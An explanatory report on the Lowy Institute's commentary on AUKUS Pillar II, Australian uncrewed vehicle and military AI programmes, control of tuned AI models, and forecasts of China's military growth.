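# The Lowy Institute on military AI, AUKUS Pillar II and Australian defence technology

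## The Lowy Institute's defence writing and the AUKUS technology programme

The Lowy Institute is a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. Its staff publish research on Australia's place in the world, and its online magazine, The Interpreter, carries short commentary by staff and outside writers. Both cover how artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed vehicles will change the defence of Australia, which has a small military in a region where China's forces are growing fast. Much of the debate concerns AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Australia acquires nuclear-powered submarines under Pillar I of the partnership, and the three countries work together on other advanced military technology, including AI, under Pillar II.

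### The institute, its money and its authors

The Australian businessman Sir Frank Lowy founded the institute in 2003 with a gift that covered all its early costs, and the Lowy family still gives a large sum each year. The institute is a charitable non-profit company, and its managers say that having a wide mix of funders stops any one funder from influencing the research. Its funders include Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, which pays for projects such as the institute's maps of aid to the Pacific and Southeast Asia, and the Japanese energy company INPEX, which is backing a new Japan Security Chair.

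The Department of Defence has also funded the institute, which matters because so much of the institute's defence writing judges that department. The Australian Department of Defence's *2025 Strategic Policy Grants Program* (2025) lists the institute as a recipient, and GrantConnect, the government's register of grants, records an earlier award from the 2019 round. The sums look small. Defence Connect's *Defence awards $5.7m in grants to support strategic policy research* puts the 2025 round at 23 grants worth up to A$5.7 million in total, or just under A$250,000 each on average, though the institute's own share could be higher or lower. The department asked applicants to answer one of five set questions or take up a theme from its 2024 strategy. If the money influences think tanks, it probably affects which subjects they study more than what they conclude.

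The International Security Program produces most of the Lowy Institute's staff work on defence. According to the institute's *Research Overview*, the program covers strategic dynamics and security risks, with an emphasis on Indo-Pacific Asia. Its director is Sam Roggeveen, who, according to his Lowy Institute profile, was an analyst at two Australian intelligence agencies before serving as founding editor of The Interpreter from 2007 to 2014. He also wrote *The Echidna Strategy* (2023), a book on Australian security.

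Mick Ryan, a retired major general with 35 years in the Australian Army, became Senior Fellow for Military Studies in July 2024. When appointing him, the Lowy Institute (2024) noted that he was a leading commentator on the war in Ukraine. He has commercial ties to the industry he writes about. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mick Ryan* profile lists him as a strategic adviser to Skydio, an American drone maker, and to Beaten Zone, an Australian defence venture capital company. These ties are relevant to his calls for Australia to buy many more drones, though they don't make his arguments wrong. David Vallance, a research associate, worked as a consultant on projects within the headquarters of the Australian Defence Force (ADF), Defence's science agency and the Navy, according to the Lowy Institute's *David Vallance* profile. All three have worked inside the Australian defence establishment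 or close to it.

### Long papers and short articles

The institute publishes long research papers called Analyses, which include references and explain their methods so that readers can check the figures. In *Understanding the Chinese military threat to Australia*, published in June 2026, for example, Roggeveen and Vallance forecast China's defence budget. They start from an outside estimate of US$474 billion for 2024, because the official Chinese figure leaves out research, foreign purchases and paramilitary forces. They assume that future growth will match the average of the past decade and arrive at about US$977 billion in 2035, which implies growth of roughly 6.8 per cent a year. A reader who thinks this rate is too high can redo the calculation with a lower one, such as 5 per cent, which gives about US$811 billion.

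Roggeveen and Vallance also acknowledge that they examine what China could do to Australia without judging why it would, and that they set aside nuclear weapons, the damage an attack would cause, and how well the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could use its equipment. Their forecast of 25 nuclear-powered attack submarines by 2035 is therefore decent evidence of the size of a future fleet if present trends hold, but not that an attack is likely. They warn that the forecast may prove too low, since a shipyard in Shanghai launched what looks like a new nuclear-powered class in May 2026.

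An Interpreter article has room to explain a problem and argue a point, but seldom to set out a whole forecast. Vallance, for instance, also wrote about the puzzle of China's defence budget in the magazine. Many contributors are outsiders, including academics, former officers and people in the defence industry, and each gives a personal view. An article can establish that a person with relevant experience holds a view, and why. For any figure or account of an event, the evidence is the underlying source.

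Staff also write short opinion pieces, which can be blunt. In one about Ukrainian drone strikes, Ryan calls the Australian government "indifferent to defence issues", which at least suggests that Defence grants have not stopped staff from criticising the government.

### Pillar II, from a list of technologies to a product

A 2023 account by the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, traces Pillar II to a list of four areas in the September 2021 AUKUS announcement: cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and additional undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the partners added hypersonic weapons and defences against them, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. The last two are ways of working rather than technologies, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* page now lists only the six technical fields,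 with AI and autonomy as a single entry.

The first practical demonstration that the partners publicised was of AI. In April 2023, in the United Kingdom, they flew a group of drones that worked together to detect and track military targets in real time. Such software learns from examples, and it tends to do worse when the terrain, weather or targets differ from those examples. Normally engineers would gather new data, retrain the model on the ground and load the new version before the next flight. In the trial, they retrained models while the aircraft were flying, and the three countries exchanged models. The governments called both of these world firsts. If this works reliably, an ally whose model has already learned to recognise a new vehicle could pass that ability to the others within one operation. But the centre's account includes no detection or error rates, so the trial is evidence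 of little more than that the exchange was technically possible.

The centre found that Australia had set aside A$151.6 million over four years for Pillar II without saying how it would spend the money, and that Britain had announced no specific funding. The Pentagon had asked Congress for US$25 million across five projects, including US$5 million for a shared AI development hub and US$10 million for payloads that underwater vehicles could carry on three-nation missions.

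The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations were also an obstacle. They control the export of US military equipment and the technical knowledge behind it, so even a conversation between allied engineers can require a licence. In 2024 the three governments changed their rules to let approved organisations trade many defence goods and much technical data among themselves without a licence for each transfer. The three defence ministers met in Singapore on 30 May 2026 and promised to narrow the list of technologies that this exemption excludes, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

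The same meeting produced Pillar II's first "signature project", after some years in which, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* recalls, critics had complained of slow progress. The project covers payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. A payload is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a sensor or a weapon. Enabling systems let vehicles share information and work with other craft, crewed or not. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) sets out two phases:

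- Each country first develops its own payloads, concentrating on a different type of effect, and builds them so that the other two can fit them to their vehicles.
- The three then design and produce payloads and supporting technology jointly.

The partners are agreeing on common standards and control systems so that their separate submarine drones can carry each other's equipment, rather than building a common drone. The idea had already appeared in the Pentagon's US$10 million request three years earlier. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said in the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026) that the three countries were putting in "real money", but the fact sheet gives no amount.

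A series of sea trials followed. In July, Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) reported that the three navies had tested underwater surveillance technology in Exercise Lanternfish. In August, the Australian support ship ADV Guidance went to Hawaii for Pillar II undersea trials with the Americans, according to Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026). The largest event on the public record was Maritime Big Play, held off San Diego in October. Just before it began, the government revealed that it had been fitting payloads to three Australian vehicles. The examples given in the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) are supply caches, sea mines and small aircraft that a vehicle can release at a distance.

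The exercise used AI mainly to coordinate underwater vehicles. Radio barely penetrates seawater and acoustic signals are slow and patchy, so an operator ashore cannot steer a group of submerged vehicles minute by minute. One British company, DAS, showed software that lets such vehicles divide tasks among themselves. Another, SEA, showed a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will work in given conditions. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which reprints a British government item, quotes a DAS consultant saying that the vehicles can cooperate "with less reliance on C2 orchestration", C2 being command and control. Nearly all the public information about these trials comes from governments and the companies taking part. It shows that the equipment went to sea but not how well it performed.

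### Australia's own vehicles and what they cost

Most of the Australian hardware in these trials belongs to national programmes that Australia would run with or without AUKUS. The largest at sea is Ghost Shark, a long-range undersea vehicle for surveillance and strike, which the Navy developed with Anduril Australia, a subsidiary of an American defence company. The government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet after three prototypes were built, and by October 2026 ministers said production was speeding up. Speartooth, a smaller undersea vehicle from the Australian company C2 Robotics, also received new payloads.

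Bluebottle is a much simpler surface vessel from the Australian company Ocius that runs on sun, wind and waves and can stay on watch for long periods. The Navy already uses it to patrol northern waters. McHerron (2026) reports in *AUKUS Pillar II developments* that an order for 40 more, at A$176 million, will take the fleet to 55. That is A$4.4 million a vessel. In the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, a committee used press reports to estimate a much lower price of A$1–1.2 million. The order may include support and equipment as well as hulls, but the gap is a reason to treat any unit price in this field with care.

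The main air project is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing Australia built with the Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters and take over some of their work. In December 2025 the government announced a further A$1.4 billion for a first operational fleet.

These purchases fall under the National Defence Strategy, the government's main defence planning document, issued in 2024 and again in April 2026. Its central idea is denial, or discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* summary also puts more emphasis on self-reliance and on lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. The accompanying spending plan, the department's *2026 Integrated Investment Program*, allots A$12–15 billion to autonomous and uncrewed systems in the decade to 2035–36, with up to A$8.1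 billion for air, A$4.5 billion for sea and A$2.4 billion for land. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that the total is A$2–5 billion more than in 2024 and includes A$2.2–3.1 billion for smaller systems. The whole allotment is around 3 per cent of a program of about A$425 billion.

Other official totals are larger. The figure of up to A$22 billion in the Australian Defence Ministers' *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026) is larger because it includes defences against drones. The ministers' October figure of up to A$5.8 billion for autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare is harder to explain, because it exceeds the A$4.5 billion that the April plan gave for the entire maritime domain. Either the government has added money or the October total includes items that the April one did not, but the October announcement doesn't make clear which.

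### Uncrewed vehicles, autonomous weapons and AI that advises

Arguments about "military AI" often group together machines that raise quite different problems. The parliamentary committee found that its witnesses used "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably. It tried to distinguish the terms by defining uncrewed systems as vehicles that humans fully control from a distance, and autonomous systems as machines that use AI to operate without human intervention.

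Some equipment is neither fully remote-controlled nor fully autonomous. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the committee that Ghost Bat, which had by then made more than 100 flights, could move by itself but always had a person in control of it, and he called it "semi-autonomous". It is simpler to use "uncrewed system" for any vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person or software steers it, and to ask separately what the software is allowed to decide.

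An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and strike targets without further human action. Navigating by itself does not make a vehicle an autonomous weapon, because the definition concerns the decision to attack. A Bluebottle on surveillance patrol, for example, is uncrewed but is not a weapon. Whether a Ghost Shark is part of an autonomous weapon depends on what it carries and on whether a person or a machine authorises the strike. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A sea mine that explodes when its sensors detect a passing ship arguably fits the definition, and navies have used such mines for generations.

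AI that advises commanders may involve no vehicle. It sorts intelligence, flags possible targets or compares courses of action, and a person then decides. The worry is more about whether that person has the time and information to disagree with the AI than about a machine acting alone. Defence budgets for this work separately from drones. The 2026 program puts "decision advantage and intelligence systems" under command and control, a category worth A$14–19 billion that also pays for networks and air traffic management. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* also lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence as separate research priorities. The A$12–15 billion is therefore a budget for drones, which vary widely in how much AI they use, and does not measure Australia's total spending on military AI.

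## What Australia gains from Pillar II, and what it controls

Australia would be buying drones and military AI even without AUKUS, so whatever Pillar II adds must be something Australia could not easily get alone, such as its allies' technology and data or a market for its own products. John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen propose a similar comparison in *Undersea power* (2026), an explainer from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank. They ask whether AUKUS will give Australia more capacity to shape its surroundings and more freedom to choose for itself than it would have had otherwise. Five articles in The Interpreter bear on this question, ranging from impatience with Pillar II to confidence that drones have already strengthened Australia's position.

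### Slow progress and the choice of one project

Kieran Thompson, who manages defence and technology work at the Melbourne advisory firm Dragoman, thinks governments used new announcements to make Pillar II look more productive than it was. He wrote after August 2024, when New Zealand's prime minister told the Lowy Institute that his country might become a partner. His argument has four steps:

- The partners doubled their original list of four areas in April 2022, when they should have concentrated on the first four.
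- Thompson suspects that governments added innovation and information sharing partly so that changes to export rules would count as progress.
- Leaders then began talking about bringing in New Zealand, Canada and Japan.
- Such announcements attract headlines, but the proper test is whether the partners reach milestones in the areas they began with. They should resist adding more until they do.

Thompson offers little direct evidence of motive, and the dates fit only part of his case. The list of technologies grew seven months after AUKUS began, which seems too early for anyone to be hiding slow results. He is more persuasive about the talk of new members, which peaked nearly three years in, when critics were already complaining. He also credits the partners with real work, including the 2023 drone trial, and accepts that more remains secret. Another contributor to the Lowy Institute's magazine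 thought the work had moved steadily, mostly out of public view.

Dean and Nason (2025) judged Pillar II more harshly in *AUKUS Pillar II Is Failing in Its Mission*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks. Both work with the United States Studies Centre, and Peter Dean helped run the secretariat of Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review. They call Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem" because the partners chose technologies before agreeing on what they needed them for. Problems with staffing and money made this worse. Australia's submarine agency had more than 550 employees, while Britain had replaced its entire Pillar II team and lost much of its knowledge. Dean and Nason wanted one to three marquee programmes built on nearly finished technology, a fund shared by the three countries, and a senior official in each capital to push the work along.

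A year later the partners followed some of this advice. Their signature project, payloads for undersea drones, draws on two of the four original areas, a kind of consolidation that Thompson also wanted. According to the opening remarks published by the Australian Defence Ministers, John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, conceded at the Singapore meeting that on AUKUS "we talked too much and delivered too little". He was contrasting the past with what he said the three current governments had changed, so the admission was easy for him to make, but it supports Thompson's complaint about the early years.

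Pillar II still faces pressure to add technologies and members. The Australian Department of Defence still lists six fields of technology. Even *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused, it may become just a pile*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, that calls for a narrower programme, proposes adding air and missile defence. The Washington Times reported in September 2024 that the partners were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea and exploring work with Japan on maritime drones. Japan has since joined a trial in which operators used sound to send new tasks to a submerged vehicle. But the signature project equips only the fleets of the three original partners. Working with outsiders on single trials seems a reasonable way to get their help without the delays of a larger membership.

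### Money, payloads and what AUKUS adds

The shared fund never appeared. Healey promised more than £150 million of British money for the signature project, and Australia will pay for its part out of its ordinary defence investment program. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, defended this approach in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). Companies often ask him where the Pillar II contracts are. He answers that Defence deliberately avoided separate contracts because innovation schemes run apart from normal purchasing often struggle. A project inside the main program has a budget and, just as important, a part of the military that wants the product.

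Dean and Nason had seen the same arrangement as a weakness, since AUKUS work with no money of its own can lose out to national priorities. The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast—after we fix it* also calls for dedicated funding. The concern is reasonable, but Nockels's method probably gets equipment into service sooner. It also makes the contribution of AUKUS harder to see. He told the webinar that Australia would concentrate on payloads already under consideration for its national program, which it might have bought anyway.

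The clearer gain is access to what the other two countries make, since each will offer its payloads to the others to buy. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reports that Britain will lead on three, for use across all three fleets from 2027:

- A synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes collected along the vehicle's path into an image as sharp as one from a much longer sonar.
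- A sensor for hunting submarines that a vehicle can release.
- A releasable "non-kinetic effector", meaning a device that acts on a target without striking it. The article doesn't specify how.

If the common standards work, an Australian vehicle could carry a British sonar, and Australia would not have to invent its own. Some evidence suggests that such combinations are feasible. On 13 September 2026, off Scotland, Britain's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an inert Mk 48 torpedo, which the United States and Australia developed together. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, explains that the aim was to prove the connection between weapon and vehicle. A single launch of an unarmed torpedo is still far from routine use, and the trade publication Baird Maritime calls the 2027 delivery target "a big if".

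### Measuring a result

Nockels says Pillar II has produced results, and he blames secrecy for critics' impression that it has delivered nothing. He listed unclassified work from the previous year. For example, operators in Australia had controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters, and an exercise off Australia's east coast in late 2025 had tried out about 30 industry products. In July 2025, the partners had also put jointly developed AI on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The P-8A drops floating microphones called sonobuoys, and its crew must pick out the faint sound of a submarine from a lot of noise. The Australian Department of Defence separately claims that the software helps crews find and identify submarines faster than people could alone, but it doesn't publish how much faster or how often the software is wrong.

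The trade figures are more solid. About 620 Australian organisations have registered to use the licence-free export rules, and they have sent more than A$460 million of goods and technology to Britain and the United States, or roughly A$740,000 each over nearly two years. It is unclear how much of this trade is new, because companies would have exported some of it anyway under the old permits.

Bryce Barros, a non-resident fellow of ASPI, proposes a stricter measure in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026). The partners would start with a military problem they share and check whether existing equipment or a change of tactics could solve it. They would experiment only on what those could not solve. Success would mean meeting an agreed standard of performance, and the partners would measure the time from agreeing on a need to first putting equipment in service. This is a better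 test than counting trials, because the number of trials can grow without any unit receiving anything.

The signature project's delivery time depends on the starting date used. If the first payloads arrive during 2027, they will have taken between seven and nineteen months from the project's announcement, or between five and just over six years from September 2021, when the partners first named undersea technology as a priority. Ministers have an obvious reason to prefer the shorter figure, so the partners would need to publish the date on which they agreed the technology was needed.

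Frank Rose is more hopeful in the Lowy Institute's *Beyond submarines*, arguing that Pillar II could bring meaningful operational advantages within this decade. He urges the partners to give priority to autonomous systems for sea and air, and thinks Pillar II could define AUKUS's legacy more than the submarines. The partners now have a maritime project and a delivery date that fit his forecast. They have no signature project for air systems, and Australia's main effort there, Ghost Bat, is a national one. Delivery alone would not secure an advantage, which also depends on how well the equipment performs against an opponent's.

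Other projects might have met Barros's test as well. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026), published four months before the Singapore announcement, looked for serious military problems that existing or nearly finished AI could help to solve, and suggested three projects:

- An AUKUS version of Replicator, a US scheme to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. Building some of them in Australia and Britain would spread production and ease the load on American factories.
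- A link to the Joint Fires Network, which uses AI to combine battlefield data for US commanders in the Indo-Pacific. The partners could try it out at Maritime Big Play.
- An innovation competition on moving supplies under attack, which defence leaders had named in September 2024 as one of four shared problems.

The last of the three has the best historical support. In 1991 an AI planning tool that compared ways of moving equipment to the Gulf helped get American tanks and artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks early. Much of the case for the other two comes from American officials' statements about what the technology can do. Scale is also an obstacle for the first, because Replicator was meant to field drones by the thousand and Australia's planned fleet of 55 Bluebottles is one of its larger drone purchases. The partners adopted none of the three outright, although the supply caches that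 Australia has tested on its vehicles are a modest step towards the last.

### Who sees what the sensors find

Nicolas Groffman is more concerned with who receives the new sensors' data than with the sensors themselves. He is general counsel of Fitzroy Exports, a defence firm, so he knows export rules professionally and may have a commercial interest in them.

He starts from the fact that raw data reveals information about the sensor that collected it. From an underwater recording, a skilled analyst may learn the microphone's location, its range and which vessels its owner can already identify by sound. Owners therefore prefer to share their conclusions and keep the recordings. Australia's export laws reinforce this preference, because the 2024 reforms that eased transfers within AUKUS also tightened controls on giving sensitive technology to most other foreigners.

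Groffman expects a tiered system. A limited group of agencies and contractors in the three AUKUS countries will see the most sensitive data. Close partners such as Japan and South Korea may contribute technology or receive selected products. Pacific, Southeast Asian and Indian Ocean states will receive warnings but have little say over what the system collects or when its owners withhold information.

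He gives the example of a coast guard that receives an AUKUS warning about a suspicious ship near an undersea cable. It doesn't see the sound recording, satellite track or intercepted signals behind the warning. The ship might be preparing to cut the cable, or it might have engine trouble. If the coast guard boards a harmless foreign ship, its government has to deal with the diplomatic row with no evidence to show in its defence. If the coast guard does nothing and the cable is cut, it takes the blame.

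Without knowing the system's error rate, a coast guard can't tell whether a warning is likely to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ships pass the cable in a month and one means harm. If the system catches a hostile ship nine times in ten and wrongly flags one harmless ship in a hundred, it will raise about ten false alarms a month, and only about one warning in twelve will be real. A coast guard that knew this would probably radio the ship or send an aircraft before boarding.

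Groffman accepts that the tiers are unavoidable and wants AUKUS to set rules for them. Partners should know what they may see, what they may challenge, what they may help to build, and how they can move closer to the core. A state that can't have raw data might still receive a confidence level with each warning and a way to question it. States that met higher standards of cybersecurity and export control could earn deeper access.

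Confidence levels would help the coast guard a good deal, but they would also reveal a little about AUKUS's surveillance. A partner that collected enough of them could see where they were lower and guess where AUKUS has fewer sensors. Poorer states might never be able to afford the security that deeper access requires. Groffman's example is hypothetical, and he cites no case in which a partner acted wrongly on a warning with little supporting information, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

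Regional states can partly escape it by owning sensors. Maitem (2026) reports in *Philippines taps 'smarter, cheaper' Australian drones to deter China* that Australia has given the Philippine coast guard aerial and undersea drones. Analysts there expect the drones to help Manila record Chinese intrusions. A coast guard with its own recordings can check a warning and publish the evidence, if the supplier's terms allow it.

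The same difficulty could affect Australia, although Groffman puts it at the centre. The US Studies Centre's brief says that a shared battlefield picture would leave each ally in control of its own policy. But if Australia relied on the Joint Fires Network, American software would do much of the sorting of information before Australian commanders saw it. The commanders would still be free to decide, but they would be using a picture they had only partly made.

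### Australia as a supplier

The Lowy Institute's *Drones give Australia a stronger hand in AUKUS*, which The Interpreter published in December 2026, makes the most optimistic case of the five. Naval power used to require large ships, large crews and budgets few countries could afford, but uncrewed vessels lower those costs. Australia has few people to watch a huge coastline, so its companies learned early to build vessels that travel far and stay out for months. Other countries now want these vessels, and the article concludes that Australia's relationship with the United States is becoming more reciprocal.

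The evidence consists of orders and trials for two Australian companies. Ocius's Bluebottles are going to Fiji, and Japan's navy will test one in the first half of 2027. C2 Robotics has sold Speartooth vehicles to Germany and, by October 2026, had delivered its first to the US Navy. These are real signs of demand, though the article doesn't give the number of vehicles the Americans bought.

Selling to an ally gives a country leverage only if the ally would struggle to replace the product. Baird Maritime notes that each AUKUS partner is already developing its own uncrewed undersea craft. Common payload standards may weaken Australia's position further, because the US Navy could move a payload from a Speartooth to an American vehicle. But the standards also give Australian companies two more navies to sell payloads to, so they could still benefit Australia commercially. The licence-free rules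 that help Australian exporters also remove one means of pressure, because Canberra no longer has to approve most defence sales to the United States.

Ghost Shark complicates the article's case, but the article never mentions it. Australia has committed A$1.7 billion to Ghost Shark, nearly ten times the price of the 40 new Bluebottles, and the money goes to an American company's subsidiary. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) quotes the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, citing Ghost Shark as an example of "sovereign capability". In some respects it is, since engineers designed it in Australia, a factory in New South Wales builds it, and the Navy owns the finished vehicles.

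Control over the Ghost Shark's future depends on who owns the design and the software, and on whether Australia could repair, change and keep building the vehicle if the parent company or the US government objected. The announcement covers none of this. The US government can deal with Anduril directly if it wants Ghost Sharks, and Australia would gain jobs and tax from the sale but not much bargaining power. Speartooth and Bluebottle are better examples of leverage, though on a much smaller scale.

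The article concedes that Australia still depends on the United States for its submarines. While it waits for them, Australia is unlikely to risk a quarrel by withholding drones. *Unbundle AUKUS*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that critics are right about the submarines but wrong about the rest, and proposes separating the two pillars. That might free Australia to bargain harder over technology, but it would also mean giving up or renegotiating the submarine pillar, which matters most to all three governments. The sales to Fiji and Germany needed no help from AUKUS, so by Blaxland and Rosengreen's comparison they are weak evidence of what the partnership has added.

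### When a model learns from a secret

Questions of ownership are even harder with AI models. Around the start of September 2026, Richard Marles went to San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to find a "second home" in Australia. The Lowy Institute's *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds*, an Interpreter article from later that month, discusses what would make such AI Australian enough to count as sovereign.

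Australia can mark intelligence AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only), which restricts it to Australian personnel. The marking works well for a document. The article gives the example of an American model that Australia improves with years of AUSTEO intelligence. Such a model is plausible, since Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of Defense already provides for prototype models tuned on American defence data.

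A model's abilities lie in its weights, a vast set of numbers that training adjusts. Tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as recordings of submarines, and may make the model much better at recognising an adversary's submarine. The recordings stay in a secure system with their markings intact, but anyone who obtains the new weights can use that ability without seeing the recordings. The AUSTEO rules protect the recordings but do not settle who controls what the model learned from them.

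The tuned weights are a computer file. Australia could deal with the theft or sharing of the tuned model by marking the whole file AUSTEO, keeping it on Australian servers and never giving it to the company. Australia would still not control the underlying American model, which the company updates and US law governs.

It would also interfere with Pillar II. The three countries exchanged AI models in the 2023 drone trial, and the software on the P-8A analyses sonobuoy data from all of them. A model that Australia keeps to itself can't help its allies. If Australia shares it, they gain an ability derived from Australian secrets without receiving any documents. That may be a good trade, especially if they share their models in return, and it usually reveals less than giving them the recordings. But the governments should make that decision deliberately, and a system of document markings doesn't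 prompt them to.

The article compares this with the F-35, an American fighter that Australia flies. The aircraft needs regular reprogramming, including mission data files that help it recognise what its sensors detect. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce that data. Owning the jet gives Australia only part of the control over it, and the laboratory gives it a role in the rest. The comparison is useful but limited, because an F-35 serves for decades, while AI companies replace their models in months. According to the article, Australia could negotiate perfect access to today's best model and find within six months that the ability it wanted was in a successor model instead.

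Suppose Defence takes four months to tune a model, test it and approve it for secret work. If a successor appears after six months, Australia has the best system available for two months and then has to start again, because the tuning doesn't simply transfer to the new model.

How much a model's retirement matters depends on the task and the contract. If the model runs on the company's servers, Australia can lose access altogether. If Australia holds a copy, the model remains available but becomes outdated. A model tuned to recognise submarines could still be useful for years because navies replace submarines slowly. An outdated model would be far more dangerous in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newest one. Australia would want the right to keep running a retired model, early notice of its replacement, and permission to tune the successor on its own servers. A data centre on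 Australian soil secures none of these, since a foreign company can still be free to change or withdraw the model running there.

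## How drones and AI change the military balance around Australia

Australia's need for drones and AI depends on the forces it might face and on how quickly its own military can change. The Lowy Institute published an Analysis on each subject in 2026. The first, by Sam Roggeveen and David Vallance, forecasts the growth of China's forces. In the second, Mick Ryan argues that Western militaries, including Australia's, have not learned enough from the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

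### Counting Chinese weapons

In their Lowy Institute paper, Roggeveen and Vallance mostly assume that China will keep building each kind of equipment at the rate it has so far. For example, China has built about 98 Y-20 aircraft of all versions since 2013, or 8.1 a year. At that pace, they estimate, its air force could have 45 of the aerial tanker version by 2030 and 86 by 2035. The increase of 41 equals five years of production at 8.1 a year, so the forecast assumes that practically every Y-20 China builds after 2030 will be a tanker, though China might prefer a mix of versions.

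The forecast that China will have 25 nuclear-powered attack submarines by 2035 depends on a sharp rise in production. China has built these submarines slowly in the past, but Roggeveen and Vallance expect the pace to increase because the Bohai shipyard is expanding and should be able to produce three or four a year. Each submarine typically carries 12 to 18 cruise missiles and must return to port once it has fired them. If a third of the fleet were on patrol, those submarines could fire roughly 100 to 150 missiles before reloading.

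The steepest growth is in intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which fly 4,000 to 8,000 kilometres. China had almost none in 2016 and may have more than 1,000 by 2035. China may intend few of these for Australia, since most of its build-up is for a war over Taiwan and for the seas near China. The DF-26 can hit only northern Australia, and only if launched from China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. A newer missile, the DF-27, may already be in service and could reach Australia from the Chinese mainland.

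Roggeveen and Vallance consider other threats more immediate than strikes on Australian soil. China can already attack shipping in Indonesia's straits, cut undersea cables and break into the computer systems that run essential services. By volume, 99 per cent of Australia's international trade goes through its ports.

A defence budget of about US$977 billion in 2035 would buy China a great many weapons, but Roggeveen and Vallance leave out command systems, surveillance, logistics and training, where much military AI would matter. For example, a ship moving at 35 kilometres an hour travels more than 17 kilometres in the half hour after a satellite photographs it. Software that finds the ship in the image within a minute makes a given missile far more dangerous. Inexperience could make China's forces less effective, as the country last fought a war in 1979.

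Roggeveen and Vallance report little on drones. A new Chinese amphibious carrier, the Type 076, can launch them, and signs appeared in September 2025 that China has a stealthy drone with the size and range to strike anywhere in Australia. Nobody outside China knows whether or when the stealthy drone will enter service. It could matter a great deal, because China's existing H-6 bombers can reach Australia only from the South China Sea islands or with difficult mid-air refuelling. The Lowy Institute's press release, *China's capacity to strike Australia is expanding* (2026), lists a long-range bomber, "crewed or drone", as one of two developments that could quickly raise the threat. The other is a Chinese base closer to Australia. Roggeveen and Vallance don't forecast how many such drones China might build, and their method could hardly produce a forecast, because it extends past production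 and a new aircraft has no production record.

The institute's Asia Power Index, which scores countries' power in the region, has a similar gap. It uses 131 indicators, according to the institute's *What is Power?*, and one group covers weapons and skills that give a large advantage in war. The institute's *Signature capabilities* (2025) lists six in this group: ground-based missile launchers, ballistic missile submarines, long-range naval forces, area denial, intelligence and cyber. Neither AI nor drones has its own category, though AI could raise a country's score for intelligence or cyber. Each of the six counts for less than 1 per cent of the total, so if the institute added military AI with the same weight, even a perfect score would give a country less than one extra point out of 100.

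That would not have changed the order in the 2026 edition. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, gives scores of 78.9 for the United States and 73.6 for China. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the military gap is also the smallest since the index began in 2018. The index's compilers attribute the smaller American military lead to weapons used up in war and forces moved to the Middle East. If they kept the 2025 categories, the result reflects stockpiles and deployments and provides almost no evidence about who is ahead in military AI.

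### Why armies are slow to learn

In the Lowy Institute Analysis *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, Ryan uses Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects its mistakes but keeps its basic assumptions, while in double-loop learning it also questions those assumptions. An air-defence force that misses too many drones might train its crews to fire expensive missiles faster, which is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether an expensive missile is the right weapon against a cheap drone at all. Ryan thinks armies are good at single-loop learning but resist double-loop learning, because officers learn from doctrine what to notice.

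He compares two attacks on parked radar aircraft. In 2023 a Russian A-50 came under attack at an airbase near Minsk, far from the front. In March 2026 the US Air Force lost an E-3 Sentry parked in the open in Saudi Arabia, about 700 kilometres from Iran. The Americans had three years' warning that such aircraft were vulnerable. They were also slow to buy cheap interceptor drones. Ukraine was using them in large numbers by late 2024, but the Pentagon's first reported inquiry about buying them came in March 2026.

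These cases are good evidence of delay but weaker evidence that culture caused it. Ukraine adapts quickly because it is fighting for survival, and Ryan himself notes that Israel's military sped up its adoption of AI after the attack of 7 October 2023. A military at peace may adapt slowly regardless of how it promotes its officers. Ryan also argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea quickly share what they learn, but he offers much less evidence that this has changed China's forces.

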